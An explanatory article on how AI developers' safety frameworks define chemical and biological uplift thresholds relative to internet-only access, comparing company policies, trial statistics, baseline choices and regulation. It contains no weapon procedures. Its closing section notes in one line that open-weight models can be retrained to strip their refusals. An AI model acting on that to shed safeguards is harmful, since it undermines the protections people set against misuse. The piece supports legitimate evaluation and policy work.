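# Setting and auditing AI capability thresholds measured against internet-only access

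## What it means to measure a model against internet access

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, policies that sort models into tiers of hazard and attach stronger safeguards to the higher tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, developers usually sort a model by how much further a person with little training could get with its help than with a search engine, textbooks and other public sources. Researchers call the extra achievement uplift, and they call the resources that people have anyway the baseline. In May 2025 the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI typically contained slight variations on this comparison, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

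### Why developers ask what a model adds

Language models learn from public text, so they can repeat many facts that would help someone do harm. Many of these facts are in libraries and on websites. A test that only counted dangerous facts would also flag a university library, so a developer would learn little from it about whether releasing the model had changed anyone's chances of doing harm.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) frames the issue as marginal risk, the additional risk society bears because of a model, relative to older technologies or some other reference point. Openly released language models can generate accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that information is also on the public internet. Researchers who do not specify the comparison can therefore reach completely different conclusions about whether the models are dangerous.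 For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for cyberattacks, the reference point is typically what an internet search returns, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes.

Even when information is public, a novice with a search engine has to know what to look for, judge which sources to trust and notice when a step has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) notes that models may let users learn critical information faster than existing resources do, or may explain variations on a step more flexibly. A model could therefore help a good deal even if every fact it states is already online. It could also state rare facts and add nothing, if it got them wrong too often for anyone to rely on it. Measuring what a model adds therefore requires comparing what people can do with it to what they can do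 with internet access only, rather than just checking whether the same facts are online.

Uplift also differs from risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a calculation that connects them. The developer first estimates the risk without the AI assistant, based on how long a novice would need to cause the harm and how willing novices are to spend that much time. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant available, first without safeguards and then with them. Subtracting the first estimate from the last gives the risk that the assistant adds. A model that greatly shortens the work adds little risk if almost nobody would attempt it, or if the safeguards remove most of the help.

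### From threat model to safeguards

Before running a comparison, the developer has to decide whose abilities matter and at which tasks. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set out the steps in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer first writes a threat model, which describes who might attempt what type of attack, the methods and targets they might choose, and how likely and how serious the attack would be. The developer uses this to work out which improvements in a model's abilities would raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and then tests for measurable signs that a model has those abilities or soon will.

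In a later version of the policy (Anthropic, 2024), a capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice. The required safeguards are the standard that applies once a model is found to have reached it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger protection against misuse by users and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Anthropic's reason was that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage.

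The right participants and baseline for a study depend on the threat. If the worry is a lone novice, the study needs novices, and the internet is a sensible baseline because that is roughly what a lone novice has. A state weapons program already has laboratories and trained staff, so a developer would learn very little about that threat from a comparison with a search engine.

A developer could instead set a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the estimated probability of a catastrophe, which is what matters but is very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as a compromise between the two, and they are the most common type for biology.

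### The documents of 2023

The comparison with search engines entered company policy in late 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts that METR, an evaluation organization then named ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its policy and published a general outline a few days later. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy should state which observed capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections contain the risk, and how the developer will catch and respond to early warning signs.

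Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model could reach the third level through either misuse or autonomy. For misuse, access to the model had to "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", and Anthropic measured the increase from "today's baseline level of risk", with "access to search engines and textbooks" as the example. A summary table in the same policy instead uses "non-LLM baseline" (LLM stands for large language model), and that day's announcement (Anthropic, 2023) uses "non-AI baselines". A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so that a developer could not excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

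OpenAI followed on December 18 with its beta framework, which had four tiers for CBRN. A model was Low if its information had "comparable utility to existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". Medium meant giving "meaningfully improved assistance" to people who were already experts. High meant giving that assistance to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and Critical meant giving it to anyone at all. Both upper tiers also had separate clauses about experts developing novel threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

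The same document has a template scorecard with tests labeled "GPT vs search". In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for creating a threat, using either a search engine and GPT or a search engine alone. Another is the same but with undergraduates. The percentages are placeholders, but they illustrate the scoring, in which a model is rated Low when the two success rates are the same.

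Neither company put a number on "substantially" or "meaningfully" for biology. OpenAI gave one for cyberattacks, where its example of a Medium model cut operators' time by more than half. Anthropic acknowledged disagreement at every layer of the problem, including over "what increase in risk is meaningful". Both companies have since revised their thresholds, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

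### Two worlds, only one of them observed

For these thresholds, uplift means how much better people do at a task with a model than they would have done without it, but usage of the term varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

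A volunteer's uplift on a task is the difference between how she does with the model and how she would have done without it. Nobody can observe both results. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, following Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Having her repeat the task under the other condition does not help much, because she has learned from the first attempt.

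A study can still estimate the model's average effect over many people if it compares the right groups. If volunteers chose their own group, the keener or more computer-literate ones might choose the model, and their better results would partly reflect who they were. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else except access to the model, so the internet-only group's results show roughly how the model group would have done without it. In 2023 Anthropic outlined an experiment that would divide people with expertise similar to that of real attackers into groups with and without the model, but it did not specify that the division should be random.

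The internet-only group is a valid baseline only if its members don't use AI. Search engines increasingly have AI built in, and participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out. Either kind of exposure tends to make the two groups more alike and the measured uplift smaller.

An average also doesn't show how many people the model helped and how many it misled. Suppose 10% of the internet-only group succeed and 20% of the model group do. That result would occur if, out of every 100 people, the model helped 10 succeed who would otherwise have failed. It would also occur if the model helped 15 such people and misled 5 who would have succeeded without it.

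### Ratio, difference and chance

There are two common ways to express such a result. If *p*₁ is the success rate in the model group and *p*₀ the rate in the internet-only group, then

risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀  and  risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Epidemiologists use "risk" to mean the chance of any outcome, including success at a task. The risk ratio is multiplicative and the risk difference is additive, so if the model has no effect on average, the ratio equals one and the difference equals zero, as the lecture notes in UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect* explain.

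The risk ratio and the difference in success rates can each mislead without the other. A model that raises success from 1% to 2% and a model that raises it from 30% to 60% both have a risk ratio of 2. Per thousand attempts, the first yields 10 extra successes and the second 300, so a threshold worded only as "doubles the success rate" would treat two very different models alike. Conversely, an increase of one percentage point barely changes the danger if success was already at 60%, but doubles it if success was at 1%. The ratio is also unstable when the task is hard. If only one person in the internet-only group succeeds, one more or one fewer success changes the ratio drastically, and if nobody does, it cannot be calculated. Readers therefore need both success rates and the number of people in each group.

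The number of people matters because chance alone can produce a difference between the groups. Suppose a trial puts 50 people in each group. If 5 succeed with the internet alone and 10 succeed with the model, the risk ratio is again 2.

The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, is about 0.16 here. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.005 for novel causal claims. A p-value of 0.16 is often misread as a 16% chance that the model is useless.

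A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. In this example, the interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a model that hinders people somewhat to one that makes success about five times as likely.

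A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce a significant result a little under 30% of the time. Raising that to the customary 80% would take about 200 people in each group. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to be clear about what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show.

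*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports taking volunteers through a trial protocol and concludes that formal hypothesis testing, and therefore designing for statistical power, does not make sense for this kind of work. It favors describing in detail how an AI system changes what people do, and argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. That premise is hard to square with capability thresholds, which exist to settle whether stronger safeguards apply. A detailed description can explain how a model helps, but the developer still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

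### Knowledge, planning and hands-on work

This leaves open what counts as success. Uplift in knowledge means people correctly answer technical questions or diagnose failed experiments more often with the model than without it. Uplift in planning means they write better plans, which experts might grade for accuracy and completeness. Uplift in hands-on execution means they get further with the physical work in a laboratory, where equipment can fail.

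People can gain in one of these and not in another. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that practitioners can do it but seldom write it down, so a volunteer with a sound plan may still fail at the bench. An attacker would also need a laboratory and materials, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that informational uplift alone may not overcome those obstacles. Help at the bench can also go beyond text. The system in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* handled video and voice as well, though its less refined interfaces made some of the study's practical problems worse.

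The distinction matters for thresholds because their wording mostly concerns execution. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) interprets developers' frameworks as largely requiring that the model's help enable non-experts to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Tests of knowledge and planning are cheaper and safer to run, but they don't measure whether people can do this. In OpenAI's 2023 template, for example, the tiers concerned the ability to create a threat, while the "GPT vs search" tests scored written instructions. If the group with the model had written better instructions, that would not have shown that anyone could carry them out, and a tie would not have ruled out the model helping in the lab, where a person can ask it what to do when a step goes wrong.

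## How safety frameworks word their tiers

OpenAI has replaced the four tiers of its 2023 framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have issued new versions since METR compiled that list, so anyone who quotes a threshold needs to give the policy's version number.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 document, has two tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. That framework has three numbered tiers for CBRN. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* succeeds its Frontier AI Framework, and Amazon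 has a Frontier Model Safety Framework. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum derived a consensus threshold from its members' policies.

A complete threshold would specify six things: who the model helps, what they are helped to do, what baseline the help is compared with, how large the improvement is, how reliable it is, and what harm results. The table lists these for the main chemical and biological tiers. Quotation marks show the developers' own words, and "none" means the threshold has no wording for that item.

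| Text | Who is helped | Compared with what | To do what | By how much | How reliably | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | novices with a basic relevant technical background | tools available in 2021 | create known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful" | none | more likely and more frequent terror attacks |
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | experts, for "minor uplift"; otherwise none | public information or search engines | none | "minimal", "minor" | none | none |
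| OpenAI, Tier 2 | novices with a basic relevant technical background | tools available in 2021 | create known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful" | none | over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, from the framework's general definition |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds | none | create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | "significantly" | none | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
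| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | the best AI models of 2023 | design and deploy a novel weapon, end to end | replaces a world-leading specialist | none | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | low to medium resourced actors | no generative AI | carry out "reference scenarios" | enough to add expected harm | none | "severe scale" |
| Amazon | a "non-subject matter expert" | other public research or tools | produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "material" | "reliably" | none |
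| Meta, High, for known weapons | small cells of low or moderate skill | none | succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows | "substantially contribute" | none | spread of medium-impact weapons |
| Frontier Model Forum | people with limited scientific expertise | other available resources | obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | "significantly" | none | none |

### Who is helped, and to do what

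The novice in OpenAI's framework has some technical background relevant to the task, and Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate STEM degree. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be anyone from a school-leaver to a physics professor. Google sorts attackers by resources instead of skill, so its threshold includes a microbiologist with a doctorate and no money. Meta's wording refers to a small cell, whose members can pool their knowledge, so a trial with volunteers working alone could understate what the cell could do.

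Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on how much time and money attackers are assumed to have. Anthropic's earlier wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. The current threshold for non-novel weapons has no such assumption, so it is unclear how to treat a model that mainly shortens the work. Cutting the work from two years to six months would let an attacker with one year succeed, but might make no difference to an attacker with unlimited time.

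Small differences in how the frameworks word the task can determine whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose a model helps a novice make a weapon but not release it. That model meets OpenAI's wording, which only requires that the novice can create the threat. It also meets the Forum's, which joins obtaining, producing and deploying with "or". Amazon and Anthropic use "and" before "deploy", so on a literal reading the same model stays below their thresholds.

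Meta's scenario for known weapons comes closest to something a laboratory study could observe, because it concerns success at complex workflows, many of which are harmless. However, Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios because it is still working out how to balance transparency against security. Google's "reference scenarios" likewise depend on threat modeling that the threshold doesn't spell out. Outsiders can therefore check the general form of these two thresholds, but not whether a given test matches the underlying scenario.

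The frameworks also differ in which weapons they cover. Google and Amazon cover all four CBRN types. Anthropic's 2024 threshold did as well, but the 2026 rewrite covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts nuclear and radiological threats in a research category without a tier. OpenAI's governance framework includes them under its CBRN heading, but Tier 2 mentions only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI also says there that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

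### Compared with what

The frameworks differ on whether a new model provides uplift if it helps novices a great deal but no more than a rival's free chatbot already does.

Under OpenAI's High tier, a new model that gives the same help as a free chatbot can still count as adding something, because the baseline is the tools of 2021, which did not include a chatbot of that kind. The same is true under Google's framework, where a footnote sets the baseline for all misuse thresholds as a world without generative AI. Amazon compares the model with other publicly available research or tools, such as internet search. A free chatbot is a publicly available tool, so on the plain meaning of the words the new model adds nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's phrase "other available resources" could be read the same way. The Forum describes the question of which baseline is better as open.

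Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons does not specify a baseline. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In version 3.0, it kept the reference to people with basic technical backgrounds but dropped the comparison, which is still missing from version 3.4. Without a baseline, "significantly help" is a weak test, since a good textbook also significantly helps a student. Assessors have to choose their own baseline, and two careful assessors could choose different ones.

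Anthropic's policy gives a specific baseline for its novel weapons threshold, but not for the other threshold. The model must do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline includes some AI but stays fixed as newer models are released.

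OpenAI's governance framework uses different baselines for adjacent tiers. Tier 1 covers models with a minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, with no date specified, while Tier 2 compares models with the tools of 2021. Search engines now have AI built in, so a model might offer a novice little more than today's search engines but much more than those of 2021, and therefore fit both tiers. A cautious reader would assign it to Tier 2, but the framework has no rule for resolving the overlap.

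Meta's case is less clear-cut than the "none" in the table suggests. The company writes that its weapons thresholds depend on the uplift a model provides, and uplift implies some comparison. It also limits its framework to "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not bring about using existing tools without general-purpose AI. That criterion determines which catastrophes the framework covers but gives no method for scoring a particular model. The phrase "substantially contribute" isn't comparative, because several things can each contribute substantially to the same result. Only the Critical tier has a comparative word, since one way for a model to reach that tier is by being able to "uniquely enable" a scenario.

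### By how much, and how reliably

None of these texts quantifies the help a model gives. The thresholds use the words "meaningful", "significantly", "material" and "substantially" without ranking them against each other. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum conceded that developers have to use their own judgment, that this makes companies hard to compare, and that a shared definition of "significant" would be useful. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, still found in July 2026 that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

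The same companies use numbers in other domains. OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. One of Meta's cyberattack scenarios concerns vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. For biology, the numbers describe the attackers or the damage. For example, Anthropic explains "well-resourced" as millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and "a small number" of specialists as hundreds. A tester can't use either figure to determine how much better the model group has to do than the internet-only group.

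Without numbers, how much help meets a threshold depends partly on the verb. OpenAI's threshold requires assistance that "enables" novices to create a threat, and Amazon's requires that a model "enable" a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon. "Enable" suggests that people who would have failed now succeed. Anthropic's "help" is weaker, because a person can get significant help and still fail. If a model raised novices' scores on a plan from poor to fair but none could finish the work, that could count as significant help but would hardly count as enabling.

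Google ties the amount of help to its result. The uplift has to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", where expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. There are two ways to read this phrase. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000. The added expected harm is

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 deaths.

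If "severe scale" refers to the attack, the model may have crossed the threshold, because it makes a severe event more likely. If it refers to the expected total, ten deaths presumably fall far short. Version 2.0 of Google's framework, as the Forum reproduces it, concerned significant assistance that substantially increased an actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. That wording was no more numerical, but an uplift study could at least measure ability directly. To get from a study's result to expected harm, someone also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

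Reliability is the element most often missing from the thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* interprets developers' thresholds as generally requiring it, but only Amazon's threshold in the table contains the word. In 2025 the Forum could also cite Meta, which had a scenario in which low-skilled groups "can consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. Meta's current chemical and biological scenarios no longer include this phrase. OpenAI comes close in a Tier 2 example, where the model's information allows "accurate and successful troubleshooting", but this describes the advice, not how often the whole project works.

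Amazon gives no success rate either. A 50% success rate might count as reliable for a difficult experiment but unreliable for a routine one, and even 10% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Omitting the rate is therefore defensible, since it prevents a developer from declaring a model below the threshold merely because most novices still fail. However, a single lucky success could arguably meet the wording.

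### The scale of harm and the steps between tiers

OpenAI uses the same sentence for the High tier of its *Preparedness Framework* and Tier 2 of its governance framework, but the two documents define harm very differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the governance framework, it includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The difference could change a decision, depending on the interpretation of "known biological or chemical threats", because a threat that could kill 60 people might count only under the governance framework.

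Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, loosening the harm requirement but tightening others. Version 3.0 covered only weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current text also covers weapons that could do comparable damage. Under version 3.0, the test was whether a model could significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current text requires that a model can functionally substitute for scarce specialists, so that a team with ample resources could do the whole job. A model that was useful to such a team without replacing the specialists might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

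Developers change different parts of the wording to separate one tier from the next. In OpenAI's texts, the top tier changes both the person and the task. The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, which involves the same actors and the same kind of scenario as its critical level, except that the resulting attacks could do "significant but not severe harm".

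The Frontier Model Forum reproduced Microsoft's three tiers as they stood in May 2025. The tiers rise as the person needs less skill or the threat becomes more novel. A model is Medium if it gives some assistance to an expert with a known threat. It is High if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat or to a medium-skilled person with a known one. It is Critical if it helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it significantly lowers barriers for a low-skilled person who wants a known weapon. OpenAI would put similar help to novices in High, so tier names aren't comparable across companies.

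The comparison with a search engine matters most at the lowest boundary in OpenAI's governance framework, between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Tier 1 includes minimal advantage over public sources and "minor uplift" for experts. Tier 2 starts at meaningful assistance to novices. Neither definition covers a model that gives novices more than a minimal advantage but less than a meaningful one.

The examples only partly close this gap. Under Tier 1, OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. Under Tier 2, it lists the kind of information a person would get from talking directly to experts, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. A novice might find both very useful. To place a model in a tier, an assessor would need to know how rare the information is and whether the troubleshooting works, and can't tell either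 from a transcript alone.

### What a crossed threshold requires

Similarly worded tiers carry different requirements. For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, plus security controls. For a Critical model, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Amazon won't release a model that crosses its threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Meta will deploy a High model only if mitigations reduce its risk to moderate or lower. The Forum's consensus threshold has milder consequences, mainly informing decisions about further assessment or safeguards.

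Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through the developer's products or stolen model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Like the threshold, the recommendation does not define "significantly" or give a baseline.

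Other AI models can still affect the final decision when the baseline excludes them. Once a model has reached Google's threshold, Google considers what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more model probably adds little risk. Anthropic also allows arguments of this kind, but if one plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. A developer can therefore say without contradiction that a model provides dangerous uplift and that releasing it adds little danger, because it measures the two claims against different baselines.

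### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that the framework must cover how the developer tests its models, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reduces catastrophic risks. The legislature left the wording of the thresholds to the companies. Anthropic responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that has its own tiers. In its main policy, the company reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

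The Act defines catastrophic risk, and its definition fills some of the six slots. It covers a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed routes is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The harm is quantified and the task is fairly clear, but the definition doesn't specify whom the model assists or how reliably, and "materially" is as open to interpretation as the adjectives in company policies.

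The Act's definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can cite a library or a website as that source, but not a rival's chatbot. This baseline is closer to Google's footnote than to Amazon's "other publicly available research or tools".

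Applying the exclusion, however, means comparing a model's output with text available elsewhere, while measuring uplift means comparing what people can do with the model and with only the internet. A developer who showed that each fact was available elsewhere would have a good argument about the information but would not have shown that the assistance made no difference.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its central word is "acceptable". Under Measure 4.2, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable. Measure 5.1, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires appropriate safety mitigations over the model's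 whole lifecycle to keep the risks acceptable. Neither measure mentions a baseline, such as a search engine.

METR (2025) uses model capabilities to define the risk tiers in an example framework drawn mainly from the Code. Its outline also has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models", which introduces a comparison with other models rather than with the internet. OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses as its public summary under the Code, describes CBRN risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The baseline for that comparison appears only in Tier 2, where OpenAI chose the tools of 2021. Another signatory could choose a different baseline, so the same model could land in different tiers under the same Code.

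## Choosing the baseline

Before a study starts, someone has to write down what the internet-only group may use. A phrase such as "public sources" leaves unclear whether that includes the AI summary at the top of a search page, a model that anyone can download, a rival's chatbot or a friend with a biology degree, and which year's internet is the baseline. Changing any of these answers can put the model being tested in a different tier.

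### The year

A frozen baseline is fixed at a past date. OpenAI's, for example, uses the tools of 2021. A moving baseline includes whatever people can use on the day of the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines slightly differently, into "pre-AI" ones without modern AI systems and "post-AI" ones that include the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use.

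The two ways of sorting don't always match. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023, is frozen but includes chatbots. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, but it has no fixed date, so it presumably includes new ordinary websites and journal articles as they are published. Anthropic's 2023 policy also excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, but it let a model drop to a lower level if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available.

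The best baseline year also depends on the task. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology but 2024 for AI research. Its High threshold for AI research compares the model's effect with what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024.

The main argument for freezing the baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone. A developer then releases five models in a row, each raising the success rate to 1.3 times what it was before. If the developer passes any model that less than doubles the previous success rate, all five pass, even though about 19% of novices now succeed, 3.7 times the rate with the internet alone.

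| Novices have | Success rate | Compared with the row above | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5.0% | | 1.0 |
| First model | 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second model | 8.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third model | 11.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth model | 14.3% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth model | 18.6% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Suppose a model fails if it at least doubles the success rate achieved with the previous model, and five successive models each multiply that rate by 1.3. All five pass, but together they multiply the rate by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. With a frozen baseline and the same limit, the third model would have failed. Five models that each just missed doubling the rate would also pass, and could take success from 1% to nearly 32%.

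The steps also get bigger in absolute terms. The first model adds 1.5 percentage points and the fifth adds 4.3, although the ratio is the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this kind of reason.

Small steps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 5% to 6.5%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group. About 90 per group would be enough to detect the whole rise from 5% to 18.6%. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will therefore tend to get inconclusive results, even as the total effect becomes large enough for a modest trial to detect.

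The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that minor marginal risks could accumulate until developers unintentionally release an unacceptably dangerous technology, which it calls the "boiling frog" scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines may prevent anyone from detecting the rise in risk.

The argument for a moving baseline is that it isolates what a particular release changes. If the developer in the example withholds its fifth model, novices still have the fourth, so withholding it prevents about 4 successes per 100 attempts rather than 14. A comparison with the internet of 2021 credits the fifth model with help that people could already get. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term, because risk across the ecosystem changes. Eventually even a mediocre model might be far better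 than the tools of 2021, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

Defenders of a frozen baseline can reply that this is the correct result. A mediocre model that helps novices make weapons needs safeguards, no matter how many similar models exist. Higher tiers can still separate the most dangerous models from the others. The fourth model's availability could also change, since its developer could add safeguards to it or withdraw it.

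Defenders of a moving baseline can also answer the accumulation problem by limiting the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must first establish a stable level of tolerable risk to compare marginal risk against. This would work, but somebody would have to measure how far the total had risen from a fixed starting point, so they would still need a frozen baseline, at least to track the total.

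Under the GAMAB principle (French for "globally at least as good") in European transport regulation, a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to marginal risk in AI. The rule resembles a moving baseline, but it permits no increase in risk, so increases can't accumulate as they do in the example, where each small increase is allowed and then counted as part of the new baseline.

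A developer can freeze the baseline for tools and still account for changes in defenses. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defenses and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as uplift grows. Uplift since 2021 therefore measures what novices can now do, and the developer has to assess separately how much damage they could cause.

### Search engines with AI answers

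A 2021 baseline excludes AI summaries in search results. Amazon's baseline of existing tools "such as internet search" arguably includes them, because search engines now show them with the results.

One practical reason to count AI search summaries as part of the baseline is that novices who search the web today see them whether they want to or not. A study that allows them also doesn't have to monitor participants' browsers. But the study would then measure the gap between two models. If search companies improved their summaries, the measured uplift of every other model would fall, even though novices had become more capable.

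Leaving AI answers out is hard because the internet of 2021 no longer exists. Since then, some pages have disappeared, search engines have changed how they rank results, and scientists and hobbyists have published several more years of papers, tutorials and videos. People have also posted a great deal of text written by language models, often without labeling it. Archives hold copies of many old pages, but volunteers can't search them the way people searched the live web in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't explain how to recreate the 2021 internet for a study.

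Blocking AI tools on today's internet is easier than recreating the internet of 2021. It restores the most important feature of 2021: a novice can't describe her own failed experiment and immediately get advice about it. She has to find a page about something similar and work out whether it applies. But blocking doesn't remove what has been published since 2021, including pages written by chatbots, bring back forums whose members have moved to chatbots, or undo what volunteers have learned from years of using AI. It also works only if participants follow the rules, and some members of the internet-only group in a laboratory trial by the research organization Active Site did not.

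Newer material and prior experience with chatbots make today's internet-only group stronger than a real group from 2021, which lowers the measured uplift. Lost pages and emptier forums have the opposite effect. The first effect is probably larger for a well-documented task, but nobody can run a 2021 group to check. The result is best described as uplift over today's internet with AI tools blocked, which approximates OpenAI's baseline.

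OpenAI's wording also specifies "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021, which arguably includes journals and databases that charge for access. If so, a study that gives volunteers only the free web sets its baseline too low and could overstate uplift.

Historical records can help set the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate risk without language models, and experts review each scenario. This approach can help establish how often people attempted an attack before chatbots existed. It is less useful for estimating how many novices would have succeeded at a particular laboratory task, because few records cover this.

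### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall copies once people have downloaded them.

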